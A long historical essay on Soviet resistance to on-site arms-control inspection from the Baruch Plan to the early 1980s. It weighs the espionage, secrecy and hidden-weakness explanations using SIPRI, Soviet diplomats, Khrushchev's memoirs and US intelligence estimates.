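# Soviet resistance to on-site inspection, from the Baruch Plan to the early 1980s

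## Inspection and disarmament talks, 1946 to the early 1980s

From 1946 to the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated, with long breaks, about limiting or abolishing their weapons. Inspection was one of the most frequent obstacles. Western governments, especially Washington, wanted to send inspectors into the Soviet Union or aircraft over it to check that Moscow was keeping its agreements. The Soviet government rejected most of these requests as legalized espionage, meaning the collection of military intelligence under cover of a treaty.

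The Soviet and American governments formally agreed on the need for inspection. Both supported the UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, which asked for the elimination of atomic weapons and for "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means". In 1961 they issued a joint statement of principles under which inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary". Two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), quote the statement at length in *Verification*. No agreement in force before the mid-1980s gave inspectors anything like that access to Soviet or American territory.

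The United States wanted a working inspectorate in place before it gave up any weapons, while the Soviet Union wanted a commitment to disarm first. The United States also wanted to count the weapons a state kept, but the Soviet Union would show only the ones it was giving up. The two sides disagreed, too, about who would employ the inspectors and whether a Soviet veto could stop them.

Both the United States and the Soviet Union proposed intrusive monitoring. *The politics of verification*, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in the mid-1980s, includes a historical count of 22 American proposals and 9 Soviet ones. Some intrusive form of monitoring was part of 20 of the American proposals and 6 of the Soviet ones. This contradicts the claim, which SIPRI found disturbingly common among American officials, that the Soviets had never been willing to discuss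 on-site inspection. The count is much weaker evidence of what either side wanted, since a government can propose inspection while fully expecting a refusal.

Before the Second World War, the roles were closer to the reverse. In March 1928 the Soviet government submitted a draft treaty on partial disarmament that provided for international on-site inspection wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of cheating, and for permanent monitoring inside arms factories. Most Western states rejected the draft the following year. Kokeyev and Androsov also cite an American instruction, in the State Department's papers for 1926, that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies or individuals. The instruction predates the Soviet draft, so it was not a reply to it, but it is evidence against the idea that only Moscow resisted inspectors.

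### The vocabulary

On-site inspection means checking compliance by sending people or instruments onto the inspected state's territory. In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, for example, the Americans wanted the right to send a team to the site when seismographs recorded a tremor that could have been an earthquake or an underground nuclear test. An unmanned seismic station on Soviet soil also counts, because it is a foreign instrument.

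From the 1940s to the 1960s, and in Soviet texts throughout, "control" was the usual word for verification by an outside body. English readers tend to take it to mean command, but the Russian *kontrol* is closer to checking. The International Control Commission that the Soviet Union proposed for atomic energy in June 1947 would have inspected and analysed. The American plan of 1946 went further and would have put atomic energy under international management, so "control" could refer to two quite different institutions. A control organ is the international body that would employ the inspectors and rule on what they found. Under a Western draft of March 1955, no stage of disarmament could begin until the control organ had reported that it was able to enforce that stage.

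Fixed control posts are teams of inspectors stationed permanently at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to spot preparations for attack. An army massing for an invasion has to move its men and fuel along a few main routes, so a team living at a large junction would notice the trains, but it would learn little about a missile factory two hundred kilometres away.

National technical means are the satellites, radars and sensors that a state uses to monitor another state without entering its territory. The standard example is an American satellite photographing a Soviet missile field so that analysts can count the silos. This kind of monitoring doesn't require the other state's cooperation. Baker, Hart and Doherty point out in *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, a 1983 report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, that inspectors can work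 only with the active help of the government they are inspecting.

### The forums and the main dates

The United States and the Soviet Union first tried to reach agreement in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. The commission deadlocked over their opposing plans and stopped working in July 1949, and the Assembly dissolved it in 1952. In the mid-1950s the main venue was the UN Disarmament Subcommittee, where the Soviet Union negotiated with the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the agenda covered armies as well as atomic weapons. The Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which opened in Geneva in March 1962, added neutral states to the two blocs. The Soviet delegation brought it a draft treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would have abolished all national armed forces beyond those needed for internal order, in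 three stages over five years.

By the end of the 1960s the two powers were negotiating over long-range nuclear weapons by themselves, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The change of setting mattered because these talks had no public audience to impress. Baker and colleagues describe the earlier negotiations as largely propaganda exercises aimed at world opinion, and Kokeyev and Androsov likewise write that both sides tended to put discrediting the opponent first. This account is probably right, since a Pentagon contractor and two Soviet diplomats agree on it.

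The dates that the later sections return to are these:

- **June 1946:** Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for an international atomic authority; Andrei Gromyko answers five days later with a ban on atomic weapons.
- **May 1955:** The Soviet Union offers fixed control posts in the first stage of disarmament.
- **July 1955:** President Eisenhower proposes Open Skies, a scheme for mutual aerial photography.
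- **1958:** Experts from East and West meet in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests and on preventing surprise attack.
- **September 1959:** Nikita Khrushchev proposes general and complete disarmament within four years.
- **1959:** The Antarctic Treaty opens every station on the continent to inspection.
- **1961:** John McCloy and Valerian Zorin agree the joint principles, then disagree about what inspectors may count.
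- **1963:** The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans all but underground nuclear tests, without inspectors.
- **1968:** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons undertake to accept international safeguards.
- **1972:** The SALT I agreements rely on national technical means alone.
- **1976:** A treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions provides for foreign observers at the blast site; the United States has still not ratified it in the early 1980s.
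- **1980:** American, British and Soviet negotiators report partial agreement on inspections under a complete test ban.

### The balance of forces

Every explanation of the Soviet refusals depends on who was stronger at the time, because a map of the other side's bases is most useful to a government that has the weapons to destroy them. The figures below are yearly estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, specialists in counting nuclear arsenals, reprinted in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The last column is calculated from them by division.

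| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 11 | 0 | – |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 |
| 1961 | 24,126 | 2,471 | 10 |
| 1970 | 26,662 | 11,643 | 2.3 |
| 1980 | 24,304 | 30,062 | 0.8 |

The American column is more reliable than the Soviet one. The American numbers for the earliest years are solid, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives the same 11 and 235. Later counts give slightly different American totals from 1955 onward. The Soviet numbers are reconstructions. In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, Norris and Cochran (1997) call their own Soviet data tentative, since Moscow published virtually nothing about its forces and the American agencies that estimated them often disagreed. In 2013, Kristensen and Norris were still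 working from official statements and US assessments in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, because Russia had released very little about the size of its stockpile.

Warhead totals also don't show how far a weapon could travel. They combine bombs for intercontinental aircraft with shells for a European battlefield. Norris and Cochran begin their series for American strategic bombers in 1945 and their series for Soviet ones only in 1956, so by their account the 200 Soviet warheads of 1955 had no intercontinental bomber to carry them. By 1980 the Soviet Union had the larger stockpile, yet the Pentagon's published count for January of that year, which Norris and Cochran reproduce, gave the United States about 9,200 long-range warheads and the Soviet Union 6,000, though they think both figures are too low. Soviet strategic inferiority, meaning markedly fewer or less usable long-range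 nuclear forces than the opponent had, was therefore greater in the 1950s than the totals suggest, and it may have lasted longer.

Kokeyev and Androsov date strategic parity to the turn of the 1970s. They argue that Soviet caution about inspectors was understandable before then but an anachronism afterward. They were writing under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government had abandoned the old policy and had good reason to criticize it. Their dating can still be used to test whether weakness explains the Soviet refusals. If it does, the refusals should have faded after parity.

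### How satellites took the place of inspectors

In the 1950s the United States could not adequately check a disarmament agreement from outside the Soviet Union, and checking it from inside would have required a very large staff. The Geneva experts who studied a nuclear test ban in 1958 envisaged 160 to 170 land posts around the world, each with about 30 people, and about ten ships. The land posts would have needed roughly 5,000 people to monitor nuclear testing alone.

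American reconnaissance satellites changed this in the early 1960s. They covered Soviet territory better than high-altitude aircraft or teams on the ground could, as Baker and colleagues explain, and they arrived just as the weapons were becoming easier to count. Missile silos and nuclear-powered submarines take a great deal of time and effort to build and are hard to hide once finished. An analyst with regular photographs could follow the construction of a silo from the first excavation.

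The other half of the solution was to limit only what each side could monitor by its own means. The test ban talks had stalled over underground explosions, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. By January 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. Besides the number, the two sides had not agreed on how the inspectors would work, who they would be or how large an area they could search. That year's treaty left out underground tests, and each government undertook to monitor the rest itself. This was a real change of policy for the United States, which had always demanded some form of inspection or presence inside the Soviet Union.

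In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number and characteristics of missiles, bombers and missile defences. The United States again demanded extensive inspection, this time of declared factories and launch sites, with a quota of visits to suspicious places elsewhere. The Soviet Union refused and publicly criticized the scheme as intrusive. By the mid-1960s, according to Baker and colleagues, many American specialists had concluded that no agreement was possible while inspection remained a precondition, and the US government began to study whether satellites and other remote sensors would be enough.

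One of the two SALT I agreements of 1972 restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and the other put an interim limit on offensive missiles. Both governments agreed to verify the agreements by national technical means only, which included satellites. They also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or use deliberate concealment to defeat it. The Soviet government, which had objected to foreign observation for a quarter of a century, had now agreed to let American satellites monitor its territory without interference.

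That concession is hard to reconcile with the Soviet charge that inspection was espionage, if the charge is taken entirely at face value. A photograph that lets an analyst count silos for a treaty also shows a targeting officer where they are, and SIPRI notes that the methods of treaty monitoring and military intelligence are indistinguishable. Three circumstances may explain the concession: the satellites would fly whether or not Moscow consented, the Soviet Union had its own, and by 1972 it was no longer the far weaker party. None of these applied when foreign inspectors sought entry to a missile plant in 1955.

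The lack of on-site inspection restricted what negotiators could limit. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see them. Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and when the Americans proposed a ban on multiple warheads during the talks, they included on-site inspection, which the Soviet side flatly refused. The SALT II treaty of 1979 partly solved the problem with counting rules and agreed external differences between weapons, so that aircraft and missiles could be categorized from photographs. The Soviet delegation even provided official figures for its own launchers and heavy bombers. According to SIPRI, its chief, Vladimir Semyonov, told his American counterpart that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history".

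By then American interest in on-site inspection was reviving. Mobile missiles can move between satellite passes, and a nuclear-armed cruise missile looks the same from above as a conventional one. Many in Washington also suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating on existing agreements. When the Reagan administration proposed opening all military and government-run facilities to short-notice inspection under a ban on chemical weapons, Moscow immediately condemned the plan. A Soviet statement from those years, quoted by SIPRI, rejects such inspections by comparing them to "the notorious 'Baruch Plan'" and to Open Skies.

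### Three explanations for the refusals

Soviet negotiators argued that inspection without disarmament helps an attacker by showing him where to aim while leaving him his weapons. Another explanation is that the Soviet Union was a closed state protecting its secrets, including how weak it was for much of the period. A third, the gamesmanship thesis, is that Western governments proposed terms they expected Moscow to refuse, so that Moscow would take the blame.

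## The Soviet argument that inspection without disarmament is espionage

The Soviet government said that it accepted inspection and objected only to its timing. It argued that foreign inspectors would be gathering intelligence on a country's weapons while the country still had them, but could go anywhere once the weapons were gone. The fullest official version of this argument is the declaration on general and complete disarmament that Khrushchev took to the UN General Assembly on 18 September 1959. The English text is in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (1986), a collection of official documents from Progress Publishers in Moscow. In the declaration, the Soviet government claimed that it had attached specific control proposals to all its disarmament plans. It said it would not accept control organs becoming "organs for the collection of intelligence data" while no disarmament was taking place.

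### From monitoring to targeting

An inspector's report, like a satellite photograph of missile silos, could have been used for both verification and targeting. To check a limit of 100 bombers, for example, inspectors have to learn which airfields the bombers use and how many are at each, and an officer planning to destroy the bombers on the ground needs the same information. A treaty could forbid the use of inspection reports for targeting, but no inspector could check whether the other side's air force was obeying. The Soviet suspicion was plausible, since in 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

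Disclosure would also have hurt the Soviet Union more than the United States. In 1955 the United States had about 15 times as many warheads. If the two governments had exchanged complete lists of their bases, an American planner could have assigned several warheads to every Soviet bomber base and hoped to destroy the force before it took off. A Soviet planner with an equally good list had neither the warheads nor the aircraft to do the same. The Soviet Union was protected partly by American ignorance of where its bases were, so even an equal exchange would have left it more vulnerable.

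Kokeyev and Androsov write that the Soviet Union rejected Open Skies in 1955 because of the danger of a disarming first strike. Whether or not that policy was justified, Moscow was right about the military facts. SIPRI cites American documents showing that by 1955 the United States had the weapons for a counterforce attack, meaning an attack on the opponent's weapons and bases, but lacked accurate and complete information about the targets.

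Soviet diplomats concluded that an agreement to disarm had to come before control, and that control had to match the disarmament actually carried out. If a treaty required scrapping 500 tanks, inspectors could watch those 500 being scrapped but could not visit the regiments that kept theirs. Deeper cuts would leave fewer secrets to protect, so inspectors could see more. Kokeyev and Androsov add that how much inspection was permitted also depended on relations between the countries. This makes the principle much less precise, because a government can declare at any moment that relations are too poor. Whether inspectors could count the remaining tanks became the main dispute of 1961–62.

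Soviet officials accepted control over disarmament but refused control over armaments. Russian may have two phrases for control of armaments. Morriss (1990), in the master's thesis *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899*, distinguishes *kontrol za* armaments, which suggests looking after them, from *kontrol nad* armaments, which suggests the authority to order or stop their production. A master's thesis is thin support for a point of Russian usage, but the Soviet argument doesn't depend on it.

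### The bearskin

Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador at the nuclear test ban talks of the late 1950s, compared the American approach to hunters quarreling over how to preserve the skin of a bear that was still "in the woods, alive and well". They argue about whether to put the skin in the refrigerator or in a trunk with mothballs, then about which brand of mothballs to buy, and end up falling out.

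SIPRI quotes the passage and suggests how an American delegate might have replied. The hunters don't yet know whether any method will preserve the skin. If none does, they will have shot the bear for nothing, so they should first make sure that a preservative exists and that they can get it. SIPRI then concedes part of Tsarapkin's argument. People can argue endlessly about how much preservation is enough, and hunters who insist on settling that first may never leave the house. Once they have the skin, both hunters want to keep it in good condition and have a reason to accept the best method available.

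I would be wrong to treat that last step as secure, and it is the weakest part of the comparison.

If one government cheats on a disarmament agreement, the two sides don't lose equally, because the one that kept its promise has no weapons left and the one that cheated does. The Americans worried mainly that the Soviet Union would cheat.

Still, the Soviet insistence on settling principles first wasn't absurd. In SALT I the Soviet delegation would not discuss missile numbers until the two sides had agreed on principles, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, came to a similar view, saying at one point that the only way to make progress was to agree in principle on a freeze and negotiate the details afterwards. But an agreement in principle doesn't prove that the details can be worked out. SIPRI's example is that two governments could agree in principle to invent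 an anti-gravity machine, and general and complete disarmament probably looked about as realistic to most American negotiators.

### The drafts of 1928

The Soviet Union had offered inspection long before anyone had nuclear weapons. In February 1928 it submitted a draft convention for immediate, complete and general disarmament to the League of Nations commission that was preparing a disarmament conference. In the text that Progress Publishers reprinted, a Permanent International Commission of Control would have started work within three months of the convention's entry into force. Governments would have had to help it investigate any activity, public or private, that raised doubts about their compliance. Its decisions, made by majority vote, would have bound every state. Its members were to come from parliaments and workers' organizations, while former professional soldiers, war ministry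 officials and large shareholders in arms firms could not serve.

After the League's commission rejected that draft, the Soviet delegation proposed the partial one of 23 March. The strongest military powers would have cut their forces by half, and weaker ones by a third or a quarter. The March draft allowed on-site investigations and required each state to supply full information about its armed forces. The permanent monitoring inside arms factories was a limited concession, because each factory's own workers' committee or trade union would have done it, and in the Soviet Union the Communist Party controlled the unions.

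These drafts are hard to reconcile with the later doctrine. Under the February draft, control would have started almost as soon as disarmament did. The March draft would have allowed an international commission to investigate on Soviet soil while the Soviet Union and its rivals kept half or more of their forces, which is very close to what Moscow called espionage in the 1950s.

Nuclear weapons may explain the change. A list of barracks was of limited use to an attacker in 1928, since no air force could destroy an army in a single morning. By 1955 a list of bomber bases was far more dangerous, so the Soviet government had good reason to withdraw its earlier offer of inspection. But the offers of 1928 may also have carried little risk. According to the Soviet editors of the collection, the British, French, Japanese and American delegations dismissed the February draft as simplistic and calculated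 to impress, and the State Department had already ruled out foreign inspectors in 1926. After the first rejection, Moscow had little reason to expect anyone to accept the March draft.

Part of the later doctrine was in place by December 1930. In a closing declaration to the League's commission, the Soviet delegation declined to give an opinion on the supervision of armaments, because supervision depended entirely on how, and how far, states reduced them. It also objected, on grounds other than espionage, to governments using publicity about their armaments to conceal a refusal to cut them.

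### The 1959 proposal

Kokeyev and Androsov explain why the Soviet leadership returned to the idea of total disarmament in 1959. Partial agreements were proving hard to reach, and critics were accusing Moscow of refusing full control. The leadership thought total disarmament could make it possible to accept unlimited control.

Khrushchev's plan had three stages and was to take four years. In the first stage, the United States, the Soviet Union and China would have cut their forces to 1.7 million men each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. In the second stage, all states would have disbanded their remaining troops and closed their foreign bases. They would have destroyed their nuclear weapons and missiles only in the third. A control organ would have supervised the process, with powers that grew as disarmament advanced. It would have gained free access to everything subject to control,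 and the ability to photograph countries from the air, only at the end. The Soviet government argued that by then states would have "nothing to hide from each other".

The declaration also objects to inspection for a reason that has little to do with targeting. The same plants can produce fissionable material for weapons or for peaceful use, so foreign inspectors checking a nuclear ban would need access to a very large number of plants. The Soviet government called this a sort of foreign trusteeship over a large part of the economy. But the plants would still exist after disarmament, and a state could still divert material from them, so inspectors would need just as much access. Moscow was therefore promising to accept in four years the same access it was calling trusteeship. The promise makes sense only if the real problem was distrust, which the Soviet government expected disarmament to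 remove.

In the same declaration, the Soviet government dismissed talk of Soviet weakness as absurd. Perhaps it had no choice, but the case against inspectors is strongest if the inspected country is weak, and the government's public argument left that premise out.

The plan's main difficulty was the transition, because a government that hid some of its warheads would gain most just as everyone else was giving theirs up. In *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, US Air Force colonel Shearer (1984) judged that several hundred extra warheads would not seriously change the balance between the arsenals of his day, but would give clear superiority in a world close to general disarmament. Inspectors with free access at the end might find the hidden warheads, but only after the states that complied had disarmed.

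The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 partly addressed this problem. An international disarmament organization would have started work along with the first disarmament measures, with its own staff in every member state. No new stage could begin until the organization had decided that states had completed the previous one and that any extra verification needed for the next was ready. The Western draft of March 1955 had set a similar condition. When he presented the treaty, the Soviet foreign minister offered to accept any Western proposal on control if the West accepted the Soviet proposals on disarmament, which committed Moscow to nothing unless the West agreed.

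### Why the refusals outlasted inferiority

Moscow's argument accounts for its refusals in the 1950s, when the United States could have used information from inspections for an attack and the Soviet Union could not. It also fits the Soviet concession of early 1984, which allowed inspectors to be permanently present at the destruction of chemical weapons. They would have watched the weapons being destroyed but had no right to enter other military sites.

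The argument explains less about the Soviet position on the test ban. A ban would have stopped the tests at once, so inspectors would have been checking a measure already in force, which the doctrine allowed. Moscow offered three inspections a year, and the doctrine does not explain why it would accept three but not seven. SIPRI records that the Americans called the number a technical question and the Soviet side a political one.

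A bigger problem is that Soviet caution continued after parity, when Kokeyev and Androsov call it an anachronism. They think the two powers could have agreed on more effective verification in the 1970s. In their account, Western insistence on on-site inspection, at times "nothing short of obsession", turned Soviet distrust into a stable bias that lasted until the late 1980s. They also concede that the mismatch between Soviet words and deeds damaged trust in Soviet proposals.

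Morriss also treats parity as central, arguing that the Soviet Union concluded serious arms agreements only when it was roughly equal in strength, and that when it was weaker it negotiated while building up its forces. The SALT agreements fit this pattern but contained no on-site inspection, so parity may have been enough for the Soviet Union to sign a treaty but not to accept inspectors.

A defender of Moscow could reply that equal numbers did not end the danger of a counterforce attack. Shearer himself thought that accurate missiles with several warheads had made a first strike look more advantageous to both sides. Around 1984, a writer in a Soviet military journal, quoted by SIPRI, attacked NATO's proposals for greater openness, made at the Stockholm conference on European security. He wrote that such transparency "boils down to legitimized espionage" and would help NATO target its Pershing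 II and cruise missiles.

The fear was the same as in 1955, but the proposed remedy had changed. In 1959 Moscow had promised unlimited inspection in return for disarmament. The writer in the journal instead wanted pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and not to use force, which he thought would make monitoring unnecessary. Such pledges would not eliminate any missiles, so this was no longer the argument Khrushchev had made at the United Nations.

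Shearer offers other reasons that do not depend on the balance of forces. American congressional hearings, official reports and professional journals already gave Soviet intelligence much of what inspectors would have looked for, so Moscow would still have lost more than it gained from reciprocal inspection. The KGB and the Defence Ministry, which were less responsive to diplomatic pressure than their American counterparts, would have had jurisdiction over foreign inspectors. Shearer also thought that Soviet leaders feared losing control at home and in Eastern Europe much more than they feared invasion. He expected the fear of inspectors to fade as parity brought confidence and as people who remembered the Second World War left office.

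Kokeyev and Androsov date the change in the Soviet position to the period after 1985, when a new generation of politicians came to power. In 1986 the Soviet government accepted on-site inspections under the final document of the Stockholm conference, whose openness proposals the military journal had condemned. The Soviet Union had reached parity more than a decade before, so inferiority is unlikely to have been the reason it kept inspectors out in the early 1980s.

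## The argument that Moscow was hiding secrets and weakness

People who attribute the refusals to Soviet secrecy often conflate two claims. One is that secrecy was a principle of Soviet rule, so the government hid nearly everything from foreigners, whether or not it had military value. The other is that secrecy was a military asset for a weak country, because it kept the Americans from learning how few long-range weapons the Soviet Union had and let Khrushchev claim to have more.

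If Moscow was hiding weakness, it should have become more open to inspection once it was strong, whereas a government that was secretive on principle would have kept refusing. A larger arsenal would have given such a government more to hide.

### Secrecy as a way of governing

In June 1947 the Soviet government issued a new decree on state secrets. An official who disclosed one faced eight to twelve years in a labour camp, even if nobody accused him of spying. The accompanying list of secrets covered industry, finance, foreign trade and unpublished inventions as well as the armed forces, so a factory manager who told a foreigner his annual output could be committing a serious crime.

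The Soviet government also kept geography secret. It removed Sarov, the town where physicists designed the first Soviet atomic bomb, from public maps and referred to it by a postal code, Arzamas-16. In 1988 the chief Soviet cartographer, Viktor Yashchenko, admitted to the newspaper *Izvestia* that for about fifty years his predecessors had misplaced rivers and streets on maps sold to the public, on the orders of the secret police. Foreign diplomats and journalists could not travel far from Moscow without notifying the authorities, and large parts of the country were closed to them entirely. In January 1955 the US government retaliated by closing about a quarter of its territory to Soviet visitors.

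An inspector would have broken Soviet secrecy rules by doing his job. A team sent to investigate a tremor in the Urals, for example, would have needed an accurate map to find the spot and permission to enter a closed district. It would also have had to ask local officials about mines and recent blasting, which the officials could not legally discuss. The Soviet government could have waived the rules by special order, but it would have had to do so for each inspection, on dates that foreigners chose.

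Moscow did make exceptions to its secrecy when it wanted something. Roswell Garst, an Iowa farmer who sold hybrid corn seed, visited the Soviet Union many times from the mid-1950s. Sergei Khrushchev, the leader's son, describes one trip in American Heritage's *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*. In about 1962 his father asked Garst to tour the south and see how collective farms were growing corn. Garst found fertilizer lying unused beside the roads and threatened to complain to Khrushchev unless the farm spread it before sowing. An American could therefore travel through the Soviet countryside and lecture officials if he had been invited to look at corn. Soviet officials would have had less control over an inspector, who would have come by right and could not have been kept away from whatever embarrassed them.

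Shearer connects the secrecy with how Soviet leaders kept power. In his view, the small group at the top maintained an air of crisis and encirclement because it justified the shortage of consumer goods and the lack of civil liberties. To maintain it, he argues, the government had to control what people read and limit their contact with the outside world. This is plausible, but Shearer was inferring the motives of people he could not interview. In *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965) had warned that all the evidence on such questions was circumstantial.

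Shearer's explanation also fits Stalin better than Khrushchev. According to the Soviet historian Vladislav Zubok, cited in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista 1990), Stalin had used foreign enemies to justify repression at home, and the moderates who came after him were reluctant to talk about a foreign threat because they feared damaging their own reforms. They had less use for an atmosphere of siege, yet they still kept most inspectors out.

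### What Khrushchev remembered

*Khrushchev Remembers: The Last Testament* (1974), the posthumous second volume of Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, supports the claim that secrecy hid weakness. The former Soviet leader recalls that the Americans insisted on a right to inspect anywhere in the country. He and his defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, agreed in principle to inspectors in the border regions and to reconnaissance flights up to a certain distance inside the frontier, but they would not let Western inspectors travel all over the Soviet Union. "They would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position," he explains, and the discovery might have encouraged them to attack.

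Zhukov was defence minister from February 1955 to October 1957, so the passage concerns the years before the Soviet Union had any intercontinental missiles in service.

By the time he dictated his memoirs, Khrushchev thought this reason for resisting international control was out of date, because the Soviet Union no longer lagged far behind. He would have opened the western frontier zones and all military bases, especially airfields, to inspectors. They could also have visited defence plants, but only to see finished weapons come off the line, not to analyse how they worked. He answered worries about spies by saying that each side would learn as much as the other. Soviet secrecy had never impressed him. He once asked Rodion Malinovsky, Zhukov's successor, whether there was a spy in the General Staff, because the latest figures on the Soviet army kept appearing in the foreign press.

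Even then, he wanted to keep intercontinental missiles ready as the main deterrent until the two sides trusted each other, and he only hoped that a disarmament agreement might someday include them.

Khrushchev's memoir is more reliable evidence of how he saw events than of what happened. He dictated it between 1967 and his death in 1971, after his colleagues had deposed him, partly from notes and partly from memory. According to Time's *Khrushchev's Last Testament*, voice-print analysis authenticated the tapes. Historians can also consult the transcript at Columbia University, as Evangelista did, instead of relying on the English version. But Edward Crankshaw, the British specialist on the Soviet Union who wrote the book's foreword, found it full of evasions and distortions, and thought it was valuable mainly for revealing Khrushchev's state of mind. Just before the passage on inspection,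 Khrushchev misstates the terms of the 1963 treaty, saying that it banned nuclear tests in the air, on land and underwater. The treaty covers tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater.

Khrushchev's admission of weakness is less credible than most such admissions because it did him little harm. He was proud of having rearmed the country, and describing it as weak in 1955 made its later strength look like his own achievement. He was also urging his successors to accept inspection, which was easier to argue for if weakness had been the only obstacle. The passage is good evidence that around 1970 he considered fear of exposure a sufficient explanation for Soviet resistance, but weaker evidence that this fear decided the matter in 1955.

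Sergei Khrushchev gives the same account. He writes that his father rejected Open Skies and opposed later inspections because they would have shown the Americans how much weaker the Soviet Union was. But Sergei was a student in 1955 and presumably heard this from his father, so he isn't an independent witness.

On 27 July 1961 Khrushchev received John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser. *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961), the notes taken by two Soviet officials, records him repeating the standard argument that monitoring before disarmament would be intelligence-gathering. He then added that the Americans would see what the Soviet Union had and might conclude that "you have less" than they had thought, which would tempt them to abandon disarmament.

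The sentence is confusing in translation, and without the Russian text it is weak evidence. If "you" is a slip for "we", Khrushchev came close to telling an American official that inspectors would find fewer Soviet weapons than Washington expected. He may instead have meant that the Americans would discover they were behind and want to catch up before disarming.

Khrushchev would have had trouble admitting weakness to a domestic audience. Evangelista notes that Soviet advocates of agreements with the United States often had to persuade critics at home that the country was strong enough to negotiate. Some Western analysts believed these claims and concluded that Moscow was confident at a time when the nuclear balance heavily favoured the West. The 1959 declaration, which dismissed talk of Soviet weakness as absurd, is therefore poor evidence that the leadership felt strong.

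### The missile gap

Khrushchev began bluffing before he had missiles that could reach the United States. In 1956 the only Soviet ballistic missile in production was the medium-range R-5M. Sergei Khrushchev gives a total of 426 Soviet warheads for that year and says the American stockpile was 10.8 times as large. Both figures match the estimates by Norris and Kristensen, so he may have taken them from there rather than from Soviet records. When his father visited England that April, he asked his hosts whether they knew how many warheads it would take to wipe out their island. Nobody answered, so he cheerfully gave a number and said the Soviet Union had plenty. During the visit, a new jet airliner that had not finished its test flights brought him mail from Moscow every day.

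Moscow would show off an impressive machine and hide how many it had. In October 1957 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The launch showed that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM, but foreigners could not tell how many it had built. In November 1959 Khrushchev told journalists that a factory he had visited had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. In his memoirs he admits that another of his claims, about an anti-missile missile that could hit a fly, was "just rhetoric" to make the other side think twice.

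American intelligence agencies had trouble checking such claims because U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the country. The CIA (1961) wrote in a June annex to its estimate of Soviet forces that analysts had good information about bomber production and bomber units, but relied much more on indirect evidence for missiles. This included what they knew of Soviet military thinking and of how Moscow usually ran its weapons programmes. They were largely estimating what the Soviet Union would sensibly build, and Khrushchev's boasts were consistent with a large programme.

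The agencies reached very different conclusions. The 1960 forecasts in the table come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, an American intelligence memorandum from May 1961.

| Estimate | ICBMs on launchers, 1961 | ICBMs on launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
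| Revised joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | – |

Analysts had abandoned the June figure by the end of the summer. In an intelligence paper in the State Department's published records, they reported that opinions ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, and that 50 to 100 was probably too high. They had assumed that the Soviet Union was deploying its first ICBM at a slow but steady pace, but new evidence had made them doubt it.

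The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) reduced the number to between 10 and 25. It attributed this "sharp downward revision" to new information, much of which came from the first reconnaissance satellites. The true number was probably lower still. Historians generally count four operational R-7 launchers at Plesetsk in northern Russia, or six with the two pads at the test range in Kazakhstan. The Air Force's forecast was therefore at least eight times the September estimate and more than thirty times the historians' count.

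The September estimate also strongly supported the earlier figures for medium-range missiles. These could hit Western Europe, so the Soviet Union was weak mainly against the United States. Khrushchev had made the same distinction in his threats to McCloy two months earlier. He said the Soviet Union would destroy all of Europe if America's allies attacked, but he claimed only that the Soviet Union and the United States could not wipe each other out.

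### What an honest inspection would have cost

If Moscow had let inspectors into the R-7 factory early in 1961, they could have checked the boast of 250 missiles a year against the assembly line and its records. At the Plesetsk launch site, they would have found a few large pads in the open, where crews needed many hours to prepare a missile. A visit to Plesetsk could not have ruled out other launch sites, but the factory's output would have set an upper limit on the size of the whole force.

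Inspection would have shown the Americans that an attack was feasible and given them most of the target list. Aiming five warheads at each of 25 launchers would have taken 125 warheads, or about half of one percent of the 1961 US stockpile. The Americans could not have planned the same attack on 200 launchers in unknown places. Even with perfect information, such an attack would have been extremely risky, because some Soviet bombers and submarines might have survived and the medium-range missiles would still have threatened Europe.

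Khrushchev had some basis for fearing that exposing Soviet weakness might encourage an attack. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff outlined a limited first strike against Soviet long-range forces, though Kennedy never ordered one.

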